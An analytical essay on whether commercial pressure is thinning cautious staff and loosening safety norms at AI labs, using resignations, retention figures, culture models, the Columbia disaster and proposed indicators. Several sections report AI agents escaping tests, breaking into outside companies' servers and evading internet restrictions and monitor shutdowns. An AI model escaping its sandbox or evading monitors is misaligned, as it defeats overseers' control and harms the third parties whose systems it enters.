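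Coxon's case against Anthropic was mostly a prediction. He had worked there for only four months and told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen it compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He expected that it would have to: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." Because he left before what he feared had happened, his account is weak evidence of any decline at Anthropic, but his departure is a good example of Hirschman's exit.

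Coxon also left two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested, which makes it hard to accuse him of trying to raise their price, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. Anthropic told CBS that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, while Dario Amodei said on CNN that he mostly agreed with Coxon. The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports both replies and points out how little the two men agree on what to do. Coxon suggested that a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities might be necessary. Amodei had just published an essay in favour of slower progress, but his plan did not involve stopping training.

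Three weeks later, on 1 October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The dispute grew out of an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that OpenAI accused the three of mishandling confidential information, including by sharing it with an outside safety organisation.

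The researchers disagreed. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni worked with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and the researchers' letter says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed OpenAI had fired the researchers for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. OpenAI said publicly that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), but gave no details of the violations.

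Nobody outside the dispute can tell who is right. OpenAI does have secrets worth protecting, and an employee can care about safety and still break a reasonable rule. But the lack of detail about the dismissals could make other staff more timid. If OpenAI had said that somebody sent out a particular kind of file, colleagues would know what to avoid. Without such detail, a researcher who answers an evaluator's questions may not know which answer could get them fired. The three researchers said they feared that the company's messages about their dismissal had already made people less willing to disagree.

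### Sorting the reasons

The cases fall into quite different groups:

| Main reason on record | People |
|---|---|
| Safety or the governance of AI | Anthropic's founders (2021); Brundage, Kokotajlo and Leike (2024); Coxon (2026) |
| Other ethical reasons | Hitzig (2026) |
| Choice of research or type of work | Schulman (2024); several senior OpenAI researchers (winter 2025–26) |
| Money | founding members of Thinking Machines Lab who left for OpenAI (2026), according to a former colleague |
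| Dismissal | Balesni, Korbak and Wang (2026) |
| Unstated or unclear | Sutskever and Weng (2024); Achiam, Agarwal, Heidecke and Sharma (2026); OpenAI's head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar (2026) |

The size of each group is weak evidence of why people leave labs in general. Someone who moves to Meta for three times the pay will rarely publish a letter about it, so money is almost certainly a more common reason than the table suggests. At least seven researchers moved from OpenAI to Meta in 2025, while Meta was making huge pay offers, and pay was probably a reason for some of them. People who leave over safety may also keep quiet, out of loyalty to their colleagues or because they hope to work in the industry again.

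The largest group is people whose reasons for leaving are unclear. Counting them all as safety resignations would raise the number since 2024 from four to eleven, but excluding them all would assume that those who said nothing were content. That assumption would be especially unwise for anyone who left OpenAI while its old exit terms were in force.

### Loud cases and ordinary turnover

The attention a resignation gets is a poor guide to what the lab has lost. paddo reports that Coxon's announcement had 169 million views within five days, compared with about 6 million for Leike's in 2024 and 1 million for Sharma's. Leike had co-led OpenAI's main long-term safety project and Sharma had led a safety team, while Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months. The Wall Street Journal's exclusive about Coxon, published 18 minutes before he posted, no doubt added to the attention, as did his colleagues'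 public agreement.

Retention figures give a better idea of how many people leave. The best known come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public profiles. Its 2025 report on tech talent gives the share of recruits who were still at each company after two years. The last column converts this to a yearly rate, assuming that people leave at the same rate in both years.

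| Company | Still there after two years | Implied departures per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 10.6% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 11.7% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18.1% |
| Meta | 64% | 20.0% |

If Anthropic had averaged 3,000 employees over the past year and lost them at this rate, about 320 people would have left, including Sharma and Coxon. We can't tell from their two famous letters whether the other 318 were among the company's most cautious employees or its least cautious.

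SignalFire's figures also can't show whether cautious staff leave at a higher rate, because they cover all staff together. If 10% of OpenAI's staff were cautious and 30% of them left each year, while 16.8% of the others did, the overall rate would still be 18.1%. The figures predate both Anthropic's listing, which gave nearly all its employees the means to retire, and the turmoil at OpenAI in the summer of 2026.

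SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the other way round. This fits the idea that dissatisfied OpenAI staff can easily move to Anthropic. But OpenAI had about three times as many employees, so if SignalFire was counting people, equal rates of leaving would have produced a ratio of about three to one. Anthropic's shares were also rising quickly, which could attract engineers who don't worry about AI at all.

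### Where people go and who replaces them

A cautious person who leaves one lab may make another more cautious. Leike and Schulman both went from OpenAI to Anthropic, although Schulman stayed only about six months before joining Thinking Machines. Suppose two labs each have 1,000 employees, 300 of them cautious, and 100 cautious people move from the first to the second. The cautious share falls from 30% to 22% at the first and rises to 36% at the second, but the two labs together still employ 600 cautious people.

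By moving to a more careful lab, cautious staff have made the public less safe if the main danger is that the least careful lab releases something terrible. They may have made the public safer if the more careful lab is ahead and can set standards that the others have to follow. Anthropic's strategy relies heavily on the second possibility.

Staff who leave can also reduce risk from outside. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021, founded a research organisation and later led safety work at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Beth Barnes, who had also worked on alignment at OpenAI, later founded METR. In 2026 METR investigated OpenAI's agents and published its findings, which an OpenAI employee could not have done independently. OpenAI may have lost a cautious employee when Barnes left, but METR's investigation was better informed because she had worked there.

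Outside evaluators depend on what labs let them see. They can publish a worrying result after a model is released, but they usually can't stop the release. METR also needed people inside OpenAI to answer its questions, so outside evaluation works less well if the cautious staff who would help have all left.

Replacements may be as careful as their predecessors. Glaese had led alignment work before OpenAI put her in charge of safety and research, and Jain had led safety teams. Scandinaro came from the lab with the most cautious reputation. If each of them would accept the same delay for the same risk as the person they replaced, these appointments have not reduced the share of cautious leaders.

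They may still have reduced those leaders' influence. Someone who has run a safety team for five years knows which engineers will answer candidly, and can remind the chief executive what happened the last time the company ignored a warning. Scandinaro led Preparedness for about five months. A series of equally cautious leaders who each move on before building up that kind of standing could be much easier to overrule than one who stayed.

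OpenAI's behaviour in August is some evidence against this worry. Shortly after it redistributed the Preparedness team's work, it slowed development of its next model because the model's hacking abilities had reached a threshold the company called critical. OpenAI has not said who made the decision, but The Next Web fairly observes that someone there could still delay a model even after the summer's departures.

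### Objecting from inside

Coxon urged other researchers to consider whether to keep their heads down or "take this moment to call for different conditions" (quoted in Fortune, 2026), but he did not ask them to leave. Several spoke up. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called Coxon's account broadly accurate. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution".

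These people criticised their industry, and in three cases their own employer, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. Most companies would not tolerate criticism this strong. The criticism also counts against a simple version of Hirschman's argument, in which everyone who cares has already left.

Marks added that more senior employees are generally more concerned. If this is true, it may be because cautious early staff have risen to senior jobs while less worried people have joined below them, or because senior people see more alarming evidence. Either way, people can be worried without being willing to accept a commercial loss. Marks says that developers carry on despite the danger, partly for commercial reasons and partly because they think less responsible rivals would otherwise win.

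In July, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and other AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. By September, Nolan put the number of signatories above 1,300. OpenAI and Anthropic together had at least 5,500 employees, so even if all the signatories had worked at those two companies, fewer than a quarter of their staff had signed.

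The letter is better evidence of worry than of caution. Its signatories asked a government to act, and a slowdown that applied to every lab would not put their own employer behind its competitors. Someone who would never accept a three-month delay at their lab alone could sincerely sign it. Still, it gave more than a thousand people a list of colleagues who shared their concerns, which would be useful if they ever wanted to make a demand together that required more sacrifice.

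Researchers have already won some arguments at OpenAI. Curi reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another \$25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Employees say they also helped persuade the company to work with state lawmakers instead of resisting regulation. OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a bill in California that would require independent audits. At Anthropic, researchers complicated efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon.

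OpenAI disputes how much credit the researchers deserve. A spokesperson told Curi that the company's policy positions follow from what it sees in its own technology. Other sources said that executives were responding to public hostility and had begun to treat some regulation as inevitable. If so, they had good commercial reasons to help write the rules. But a source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" the company. The complaint is fairly good evidence that the researchers have some influence, because a source who dislikes that influence has little reason to flatter them.

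These victories concern politics more than products. Cancelling a political donation saves OpenAI money, while delaying a model could lose it customers. By Hirschman's argument, researchers should win political disputes more easily, because $D$ is small or even negative.

The October dismissals also suggest that labs may be more willing to tolerate alarming opinions than to let staff share the evidence behind them, though regulators and evaluators need the evidence more. Hubinger said publicly that his employer had no plan for controlling superintelligence, and Pachocki called for extreme caution, but apparently neither lost his job. The three people OpenAI fired had been dealing with outsiders about particular systems and incidents. The comparison proves little because the companies were different.

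On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to use future models only inside the companies. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that the company might slow down or hold back.

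Axios did not say how many employees it meant by "many", or whether any of them could block a release. A few dozen worried employees could keep a model off the market if they had a veto. Without one, even a thousand might have to rely on threatening to leave, and by November a good number of them could afford to leave.

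## From who works there to what is treated as normal

Changes in a lab's staff endanger the public only if they loosen its safety norms and the looser norms change what it trains, tests and releases. These two conditions are the last two of the five premises, and most of the evidence on them comes from outside AI. Staffing and norms can change separately. For example, a lab could lose half its cautious staff and still delay every launch whose tests are unfinished, or it could keep them all and stop delaying those launches.

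### Replacement, adaptation and leadership

Suppose a lab delayed a launch in 2024 because it had not finished testing whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon. In 2026 it launches a similar model with the same test unfinished. The norm has loosened, and this could have happened in three ways.

A lab that used to delay launches for a safety test may stop doing so for any of three reasons. The first is replacement, in which the people who insisted on the delay have left, or recruits who consider the test excessive now outnumber them. The second is adaptation, in which the same reviewers are still there but, after a dozen launches without trouble, no longer see why anyone would wait. The third is leadership, in which the reviewers would still prefer to wait, but nobody asks for a delay because leadership promoted the manager who launched on time and not the one who waited.

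| Route | What long-serving staff privately want | If leaders start rewarding delay again |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | to wait, though many recruits don't | recruits comply without much conviction |
| Adaptation | to launch | old habits return slowly |
| Leadership | to wait | delays return quickly |

Only replacement requires a change of staff. *The Value of Corporate Culture* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2013) reviews economic theories of company culture that make a similar distinction. David Kreps treats culture as a reputation that changes employees' incentives but not their preferences, as leadership does here. Geoffrey Hodgson thinks employees come to hold the company's norms as their own, as they do in adaptation.

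As an example of leadership, Kroll and colleagues write that business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities around a new subsystem of the 737 MAX-8. Boeing told regulators that the subsystem had already worked well in a military tanker, although the 737 version differed in ways that pilots did not know about. This kind of pressure can affect the engineers a company already has.

One route can also lead to another. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* reports that Sam Altman explained the loss of safety researchers from OpenAI by saying that his "vibes don't really fit" with much traditional AI safety work. If he is right, a leader's outlook changed who stayed, and replacement followed. But an outlook is not a financial pressure, and Altman's might have had the same effect at a lab with unlimited money.

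### How recruits learn a norm

New employees at a lab learn its norms mostly from what they see and hear, such as a launch being delayed or a colleague laughing at the idea that it might be. J. Richard Harrison and Glenn Carroll (1991) built a computer model of this kind of learning in *Keeping the Faith*. Each simulated employee has a score for how fully they accept the culture that managers want. Recruits' starting scores depend on how carefully the firm chooses them. Managers then pull the scores up, colleagues pull them towards the average, and everyone tends to slip back a little. The employees who accept the culture least are the most likely to leave.

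A much simpler version gives a sense of which of these forces matters most. Let $x$ be the average acceptance, from 0 to 1, of the norm that an unfinished test delays a launch. Managers' behaviour expresses a position $M$ on the same scale, and each year the employees who stay move a fraction $m$ of the way towards it. A fraction $a$ of the staff leave at random, the lab grows by a fraction $g$, and recruits arrive with an average acceptance of $x_0$. Over time, the average settles at

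$$x^* = \frac{(1-a)m\,M + (g+a)\,x_0}{(1-a)m + (g+a)}$$

This is a weighted average of what managers show and what recruits bring. Colleagues' influence on each other doesn't change it, because if everyone moves towards the average, people become more alike but the average stays the same.

Suppose that 10% of staff leave each year, that those who stay move 30% of the way towards their managers, and that recruits arrive at 0.3 (all invented numbers):

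| | Lab of constant size | Lab that doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| Strict managers ($M$ = 0.9) | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| Lax managers ($M$ = 0.5) | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Strict managers who train recruits on arrival, moving them halfway | 0.82 | 0.66 |

At the lab of constant size, replacing strict managers with lax ones does almost as much damage as doubling every year does under strict managers. At the doubling lab, the managers' example matters far less because most people have not been there long enough to absorb it. Training on arrival makes up most of the difference. At a lab like Anthropic, where most people are recent recruits, the norm may therefore depend more on what happens in a new recruit's first three months than on what the founders believe.

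The calculation leaves out Harrison and Carroll's idea that unconvinced employees leave sooner, which would help a strict lab. It also assumes that everyone watches the managers equally closely, but in a lab of 5,000 people, most recruits will never attend a launch review.

### A few people who can say no

Unlike a norm about answering emails, a norm about launches depends on the few people who decide whether to launch. In a lab of 1,000 employees, 900 might happily release a model with an unfinished test, but if the five people who approve launches always refuse, every such launch waits until the test is finished. Recruits who have never heard the reasons still learn to leave time for the tests, and a product manager who wants to keep a launch date starts testing earlier.

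If the 900 want to wait but the five sign waivers, recruits see launch after launch go ahead. They may hear plenty of informal complaints, but they will plan their work expecting waivers.

Guiso and colleagues explain why the people at the top matter so much. No court could punish an employee for slightly careless work, but colleagues who notice it can shun the person responsible. This works only if the norm is crude enough that violations are easy to notice, most people share it, and the people in charge visibly follow it. A lab that replaces a rule like "an unfinished test delays the launch" with one like "we test with appropriate care" makes it harder for its staff to object, because violations are harder to notice.

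Treating safety as a value also stops people from weighing every delay against the revenue it would cost. If a company lets employees make that comparison, they will decide against the delay whenever the revenue is high enough, and at the largest labs it now nearly always is. A small group with authority can refuse to weigh safety against revenue.

However, the five people in the example cannot stop a launch over a failed test that nobody reports to them, so they still depend on some of the other 995 to bring them bad news. A norm held only at the top would probably work well for tests on a checklist and badly for problems that somebody has to notice first.

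### Do norms predict accidents?

Psychologists have tested something close to the fifth premise by comparing safety climate with accidents. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley and colleagues, 2009) combined the results of 90 studies to examine characteristics of workers, such as personality, and of their surroundings, such as leadership and climate. The climate shared by a work group had the strongest association with accidents and injuries, with a correlation of about −0.39 after corrections for measurement error. An individual worker's view of the climate had a correlation of only about −0.14.

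A correlation of −0.39 means that differences in climate account for about 15% of the variation in accidents between groups, which is a lot for a questionnaire. A group's shared climate predicted accidents better than its members' individual traits did, which is some evidence against the view that people's characters decide how an organisation behaves. That view could still be right, since the members' characters may have helped to form the climate.

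*Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) tried to test whether a poor safety climate causes accidents by separating studies that measured climate before the injuries from those that measured it afterwards. Past injuries predicted an organisation's climate better than its climate predicted later injuries. This makes sense, because workers who see a colleague lose a finger are likely to trust their managers' promises less. A company's bad climate score can therefore be the result of an accident rather than its cause.

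Safety climate still predicted later injuries, though less well when researchers counted injuries over a longer period. Some of the published links were also too strong because the questionnaires included questions about other things. Of the parts of safety climate, workers' belief that management was committed to safety predicted injuries most reliably. This fits the idea that a few people with authority can maintain a norm or let it lapse.

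These studies mostly concern injuries to the workers who filled in the questionnaires. A roofer who could fall has good reason to notice whether the employer provides harnesses. AI lab staff would have less reason to notice a gap in tests that protect strangers, so their answers may predict accidents less well.

### Advertised values and trusted managers

Guiso and colleagues read the websites of the companies in the S&P 500 and found that 85% had a section on corporate culture. About 80% advertised innovation, and 70% advertised integrity and respect. These claims had no significant correlation with how well the companies performed, perhaps because any company can easily claim a value.

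Employees' opinions were more informative. Guiso and colleagues obtained surveys of staff at more than 1,000 American firms from the Great Place to Work Institute, which ranks employers. Two questions measured how much integrity employees thought their managers had, including whether managers kept their word. Firms that scored one standard deviation higher on integrity had a market value relative to assets that was 0.19 standard deviations higher, and profitability that was 0.09 standard deviations higher. Happy employees may praise everything about their employer, so the researchers adjusted for answers to other questions, such as whether the workplace was physically safe. The correlations remained, although the researchers say these don't prove causation.

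They also found that integrity scores at listed companies were 0.21 standard deviations below those at similar private ones. This is a small gap, which would put the average listed company at about the 42nd percentile of private companies. The comparison controlled for industry, location, size and the make-up of the workforce, so easily recorded differences between employees probably do not explain the gap. Differences in character, which personnel files do not record, still could.

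Guiso and colleagues suggest several explanations that don't depend on a change of staff. Stock markets seem to undervalue integrity at first, so a chief executive who watches the share price will invest too little in it. The chief executive of a listed company also has to speak to employees and investors at once. Punishing a senior manager harshly for skipping a safety test would show staff that the test matters, but investors might wonder how many other tests people had skipped. A quiet reprimand would protect the share price but teach employees that the test wasn't important.

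For Anthropic, which listed in November 2026, the study is only mildly worrying. Companies backed by venture capital, as Anthropic was, showed no drop in integrity after listing. But companies in which one shareholder owned at least 5% had lower scores, and the usual corporate governance protections made no measurable difference. The study also defines integrity as honesty towards employees, so a lab could score well if its managers always kept their word but never promised to delay anything.

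The finding on advertised values applies to what lab leaders say in public. Altman told Fortune in *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves. He may well mean it, but the head of a careless lab who wanted to look careful would say the same. OpenAI staff's beliefs about what happens when a test runs late would be far better evidence.

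### NASA before Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia lifted off on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke apart on its return on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. Much of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report dealt with how NASA had come to regard falling foam as normal.

NASA's design rules did not allow the tank to shed debris that could hit the shuttle. Yet foam had come off on more than 80% of the 79 missions for which the CAIB had usable images. Since every shuttle had returned safely from those flights, managers came to treat foam damage as a repair job between flights instead of a danger. In October 2002, a large piece hit one of the boosters. Managers asked for a study but did not classify the event as a problem NASA had to resolve before flying again, and the study's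 deadline slipped until after Columbia's mission. During that mission, engineers asked three times for images of the damaged wing but never got them.

The CAIB calculated that NASA's budget lost 13% of its purchasing power between 1993 and 2002, and that the shuttle programme's budget lost about 40%. The programme's workforce, including contractors, fell from 30,091 to 17,462 over the same years, a cut of 42%. In 1996 NASA handed most of the daily work to a private company, United Space Alliance, which could keep part of any savings it made.

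The schedule was tight as well. The White House and Congress, angry about the cost of the International Space Station, had in effect put NASA on probation. To keep their support, NASA promised to finish the station's core by 19 February 2004, which required ten shuttle flights in less than 16 months. Managers received a screensaver that counted down to the date. If NASA had classified the October foam strike as a serious anomaly, it might have had to delay the flights needed to meet that deadline.

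The loss of 42% of the workforce is weaker evidence for replacement than it first appears. Dilution cannot explain replacement here, because a shrinking programme takes on few recruits. Cautious people would have had to leave much faster than the others, and we can't tell whether they did from the CAIB's figures, which only count jobs. The cuts probably harmed safety by leaving fewer people to investigate each problem. An engineer who wants to study foam but has two colleagues' work to finish is as cautious as before but has less time to investigate.

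The history of the foam fits adaptation better. The tank shed foam on the very first shuttle flight, in 1981, long before the cuts of the 1990s, so financial pressure cannot have created the habit of accepting it. But the pressure could make the habit harder to question, particularly in the months before February 2004. The deadline and the savings clause belong under leadership, since they changed what managers and contractors gained by flying on time.

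Columbia is good evidence for the fifth premise, because the norm of treating foam as a repair problem affected which studies NASA finished, which images it requested and whether it flew. It is weak evidence for the fourth premise, that a different mix of people produces different norms, because similar norms had survived as new people arrived and old ones left.

### Anthropic drops a pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, sets out the safeguards the company intends to have as its models become more capable. It included a pledge to stop training models beyond a certain level of capability unless Anthropic could guarantee its safety measures were adequate. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the company cited competitive pressure and a lack of regulation, and that critics saw a move away from its founding safety-first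 identity.

Anthropic's stated reasons for withdrawing its promise to pause fit the explanation that its leaders drove the change. Dario Amodei ran the company both when it made the promise and when it withdrew it, so the change didn't require new leaders. If the company's explanation is accurate, its leaders considered the consequences of pausing while rivals carried on, and decided not to promise a pause. Competition, one of the four kinds of financial pressure, seems to have influenced the same people directly in this case.

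Replacement could still have made the decision easier. Most of Anthropic's staff had joined since the company made the pledge, and people who did not join because of a promise have less reason to resign when the company drops it. Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic that month, but he named no specific reason, so his departure does not show that the pledge mattered to staff. The replacement explanation needs evidence that the workforce of 2023 would have stopped the change, or at least made it much harder.

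Amodei could defend the decision as honest, since openly withdrawing a promise the company no longer expects to keep is better than waiting and breaking it. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he wants "a reputation of telling the company the truth" and of acknowledging problems. Guiso and colleagues, though, judge a company by whether employees think their managers keep their word. Some employees will admire the candour, but others will conclude that any commitment lasts only until competition makes it hard to keep.

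Dropping a written pledge also does not necessarily change a company's conduct. If Anthropic would never have reached the point where the pledge required it to stop training, the public lost only a reassurance. But there are employees who doubt that Anthropic can safely release its strongest internal models. If they are right, the old pledge might by now have required the company to stop training, and dropping it may prove the most consequential change of norm at any lab so far.

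### "The culture is broken"

David Robinson, who had led the safety team's work on transparency at OpenAI, announced his resignation from the company in an essay for *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026. According to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese account of the essay, he had also led the drafting of OpenAI's current rules on catastrophic risk and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. A week later he repeated on NPR that the "culture is broken" (Simon, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026).

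Robinson agreed with colleagues who had left before him that AI companies are not careful enough, but he thought the problem went deeper than particular rules or laws. OpenAI releases products, looks for problems and fixes them, an approach it calls iterative deployment. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that these grow as the systems become more capable. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reports that he also cited OpenAI's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing.

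In the essay, which Constantin (2026) quotes in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, he called his colleagues people who "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices". But he wrote that the company was failing to take enough care as it "sprints from one launch to the next". He was mostly describing how deadlines affect well-meaning people, who are likely to adapt to them.

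By his account, he was among OpenAI's longest-serving employees after three and a half years, so nearly all his colleagues had arrived after him. He never met a colleague there with experience of safety in aviation, nuclear power or financial risk. Who works there may well matter, since someone who had run a nuclear plant would probably find a launch every few weeks alarming. But by his account OpenAI lacked such people throughout his time there, so it cannot have become less careful by losing them.

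His argument also suggests that a norm can stay the same while the danger grows, which none of the three routes covers. Releasing a chatbot and repairing its mistakes afterwards may have been reasonable when the worst mistake was an offensive poem. The same practice is reckless with a system that can break into other companies' computers, even if the same people follow it for the same reasons. Robinson quoted a warning from Paul Christiano, who had joined OpenAI's board a few weeks earlier, that there was a real near-term risk of catastrophically and irreversibly losing control of AI. Robinson replied that, in that case, the era of trial and error should end.

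Many readers were unimpressed by the essay. Some wanted everyone who resigns from an AI company on grounds of conscience to disclose how many shares they own and have sold, and one said it was written by somebody who had made enough money to speak freely. Wealth probably explains the timing of some resignations, but it does not make the complaints of those who resigned false. A damaging essay is also unlikely to raise the price of any OpenAI shares Robinson still owns.

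A more serious weakness is that he saw the company from the safety team, which deals with the company's problems all day. He also published his essay less than three months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Beus and colleagues found that accidents lower people's opinion of a safety climate, so part of his verdict may be a reaction to the break-in.

OpenAI replied that it was tightening the security of its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. In the same week, according to Constantin, it shelved the launch of a new Astra model that had failed the company's own safety tests. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that unfinished or failed tests never delay a launch at OpenAI. Robinson could answer that he was complaining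 about launches that depend on last-minute test results, and that the operators of a nuclear plant do not wait until opening day to find out whether its reactor is safe.

### Why the break-ins do not settle the matter

A simple explanation for the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026 might be that OpenAI had filled up with careless people. 爱范儿 describes a second failure, after OpenAI had strengthened its controls, in which a model in training got around its internet restrictions. The monitoring system alerted staff but did not shut the model down automatically, as it was designed to do.

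Other labs had similar incidents within weeks. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, Anthropic described four cases in which its models entered real outside systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

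These four companies have very different finances and staff. Their staff could all have changed, but a more obvious common factor is that their models had recently become good enough at hacking to exploit a mistake.

The number of break-ins a lab should expect in a year is roughly

$$I = T \times e \times k$$

where $T$ is the number of hacking tests it runs, $e$ is the chance that staff set one up wrongly, and $k$ is the chance that the model then gets into an outside system. Suppose a lab once ran 200 tests a year, made a mistake in one of every 500, and had models that could exploit one mistake in a hundred. It would expect a break-in every 250 years. If it now runs 2,000 tests with models that exploit half of all mistakes, it should expect two a year. Its staff are exactly as careful as before.

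Only $e$ depends directly on how careful the staff are, but it also depends on their experience and workload. An engineer may connect a test to the internet because they don't care, because they have never set one up before, or because they have four others to finish by Friday. Only the first would be an effect of composition, but the break-in would look the same in all three cases. To blame replacement, investigators would need to know who set up the tests, when those people joined, and how often longer-serving colleagues with the same workload made the same mistake.

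## Indicators that would reveal the change

A good indicator would change before incidents such as the 2026 break-ins, which happen only after financial pressure has already affected conduct. It would also be hard for the company to fake, and it would look different if the claim about staffing were false.

Public resignation letters are weak evidence that a lab's staff are becoming less cautious, because any large workforce contains unhappy people. Suppose, using invented rates, that a lab whose staff are becoming less cautious produces an alarming letter in 80% of years, and a lab whose staff are not produces one in 60%. A reader who thought the two kinds of lab equally likely should raise their estimate that staff are becoming less cautious from 50% to only 57% after seeing a letter. An event that happens in 40% of years at the first kind of lab and 5% at the second would raise that estimate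 from 50% to 89%. It might be something no newspaper would report, such as a third waiver in a row for the same unfinished test.

### What to measure

Financial pressure is the easiest part of the claim to watch, because a listed company must publish its accounts. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's amended listing document put its commitments, nearly all for computing, at about $895.4 billion. The company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Investors will now get figures like these every quarter, but nobody outside the company gets comparable figures for the other four premises.

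| Premise | Indicator | Source, and who can see it | How it misleads | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure changes who joins | Cautious share of hires | Anonymous questions to recruits in their first week; the company | Recruits give the answer they think the company wants | Recruits of 2026 would accept as long a delay as those of 2023 |
| Pressure changes who leaves | Exit rates by team, length of service and seniority | Staff records; the company, and outsiders in part from public career profiles | Small teams, transfers and reorganisations | Safety staff and early employees leave no faster than comparable colleagues |
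| Cautious staff lose numbers or influence | Safety staff with the power to delay a launch | Approval rules and records of their use; the company and perhaps a regulator | A power that nobody dares to use still counts | The same kinds of people can stop a launch, and still do |
| Norms loosen | Climate surveys repeated over time | Linked anonymous answers; the company | Recent accidents lower scores, and the respondents change | Recruits and long-serving staff give the same answers as before |
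| Norms loosen | What happens to people who object | Pay, promotion and exit records; the company | Few cases, and objectors may differ from colleagues in other ways | Objectors do as well as similar colleagues who kept quiet |
| Conduct changes | Launches delayed, tests shortened, rules waived | Dated test and waiver records; the company, and evaluators if it lets them | Better tools shorten tests harmlessly | Late tests delay launches as often as they used to |

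At a growing lab, the share of new hires who are cautious should change first. To measure it, the lab could ask each recruit how many weeks they would delay a profitable launch because a safety test was unfinished. Asking for a number is better than asking whether safety matters, since almost everyone will say it does. The best time to ask is during a recruit's first week, before colleagues have influenced them much.

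This indicator is also precise. A lab would need answers from about 390 recruits in each of two consecutive years to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 50% in the share who would accept a three-month delay. At its recent rate of growth, Anthropic adds that many people in about eight weeks.

Recruiters could also record how many new employees turned down more money elsewhere. Turning down money is harder to fake than a survey answer, but people also take pay cuts for interesting work or a better boss. The measure doesn't work at a lab that pays more than everyone else.

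Exit rates need to be split by length of service as well as by team. Baron and colleagues inferred that long-serving employees were the ones who left when a company changed its blueprint. At Anthropic, where at least 82% of staff had joined within 21 months, losing half the early employees would barely change the overall rate. The count should also include people who give up a safety job without leaving the company, as two heads of OpenAI's Preparedness team did.

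Outsiders cannot easily measure authority at AI labs, because most labs' published frameworks do not make clear who has it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a rating of twelve companies by the nonprofit SaferAI, found that only Anthropic described in detail a role like a risk executive's. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as serious as pausing development, and did not make clear who could veto those decisions. A company with such a framework could therefore take a veto away from its safety staff without revising the document.

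### Surveys and objections

Repeating a climate survey can help separate the effect of new staff from changes of mind among existing staff, but only if the company can link each person's anonymous answers from one year to the next. Suppose 80% of a lab's 1,000 employees say they could delay a launch without harming their careers. A year later, 840 of the 1,000 remain, and agreement in that group has fallen from 80% to 76%. The lab has also hired 1,160 people, of whom 60% agree. Overall agreement is now 66.7%, a fall of 13.3 percentage points.

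People who changed their minds account for only 1.7 points of that fall, and the recruits account for the other 11.6. If a company published just the two averages, readers couldn't tell whether to blame the deadlines or the hiring.

Even in the linked answers, new recruits may agree less often because they have never seen anyone delay a launch, rather than because they would accept more risk. The survey should therefore ask separately what employees would do and what they think would happen to them if they did it.

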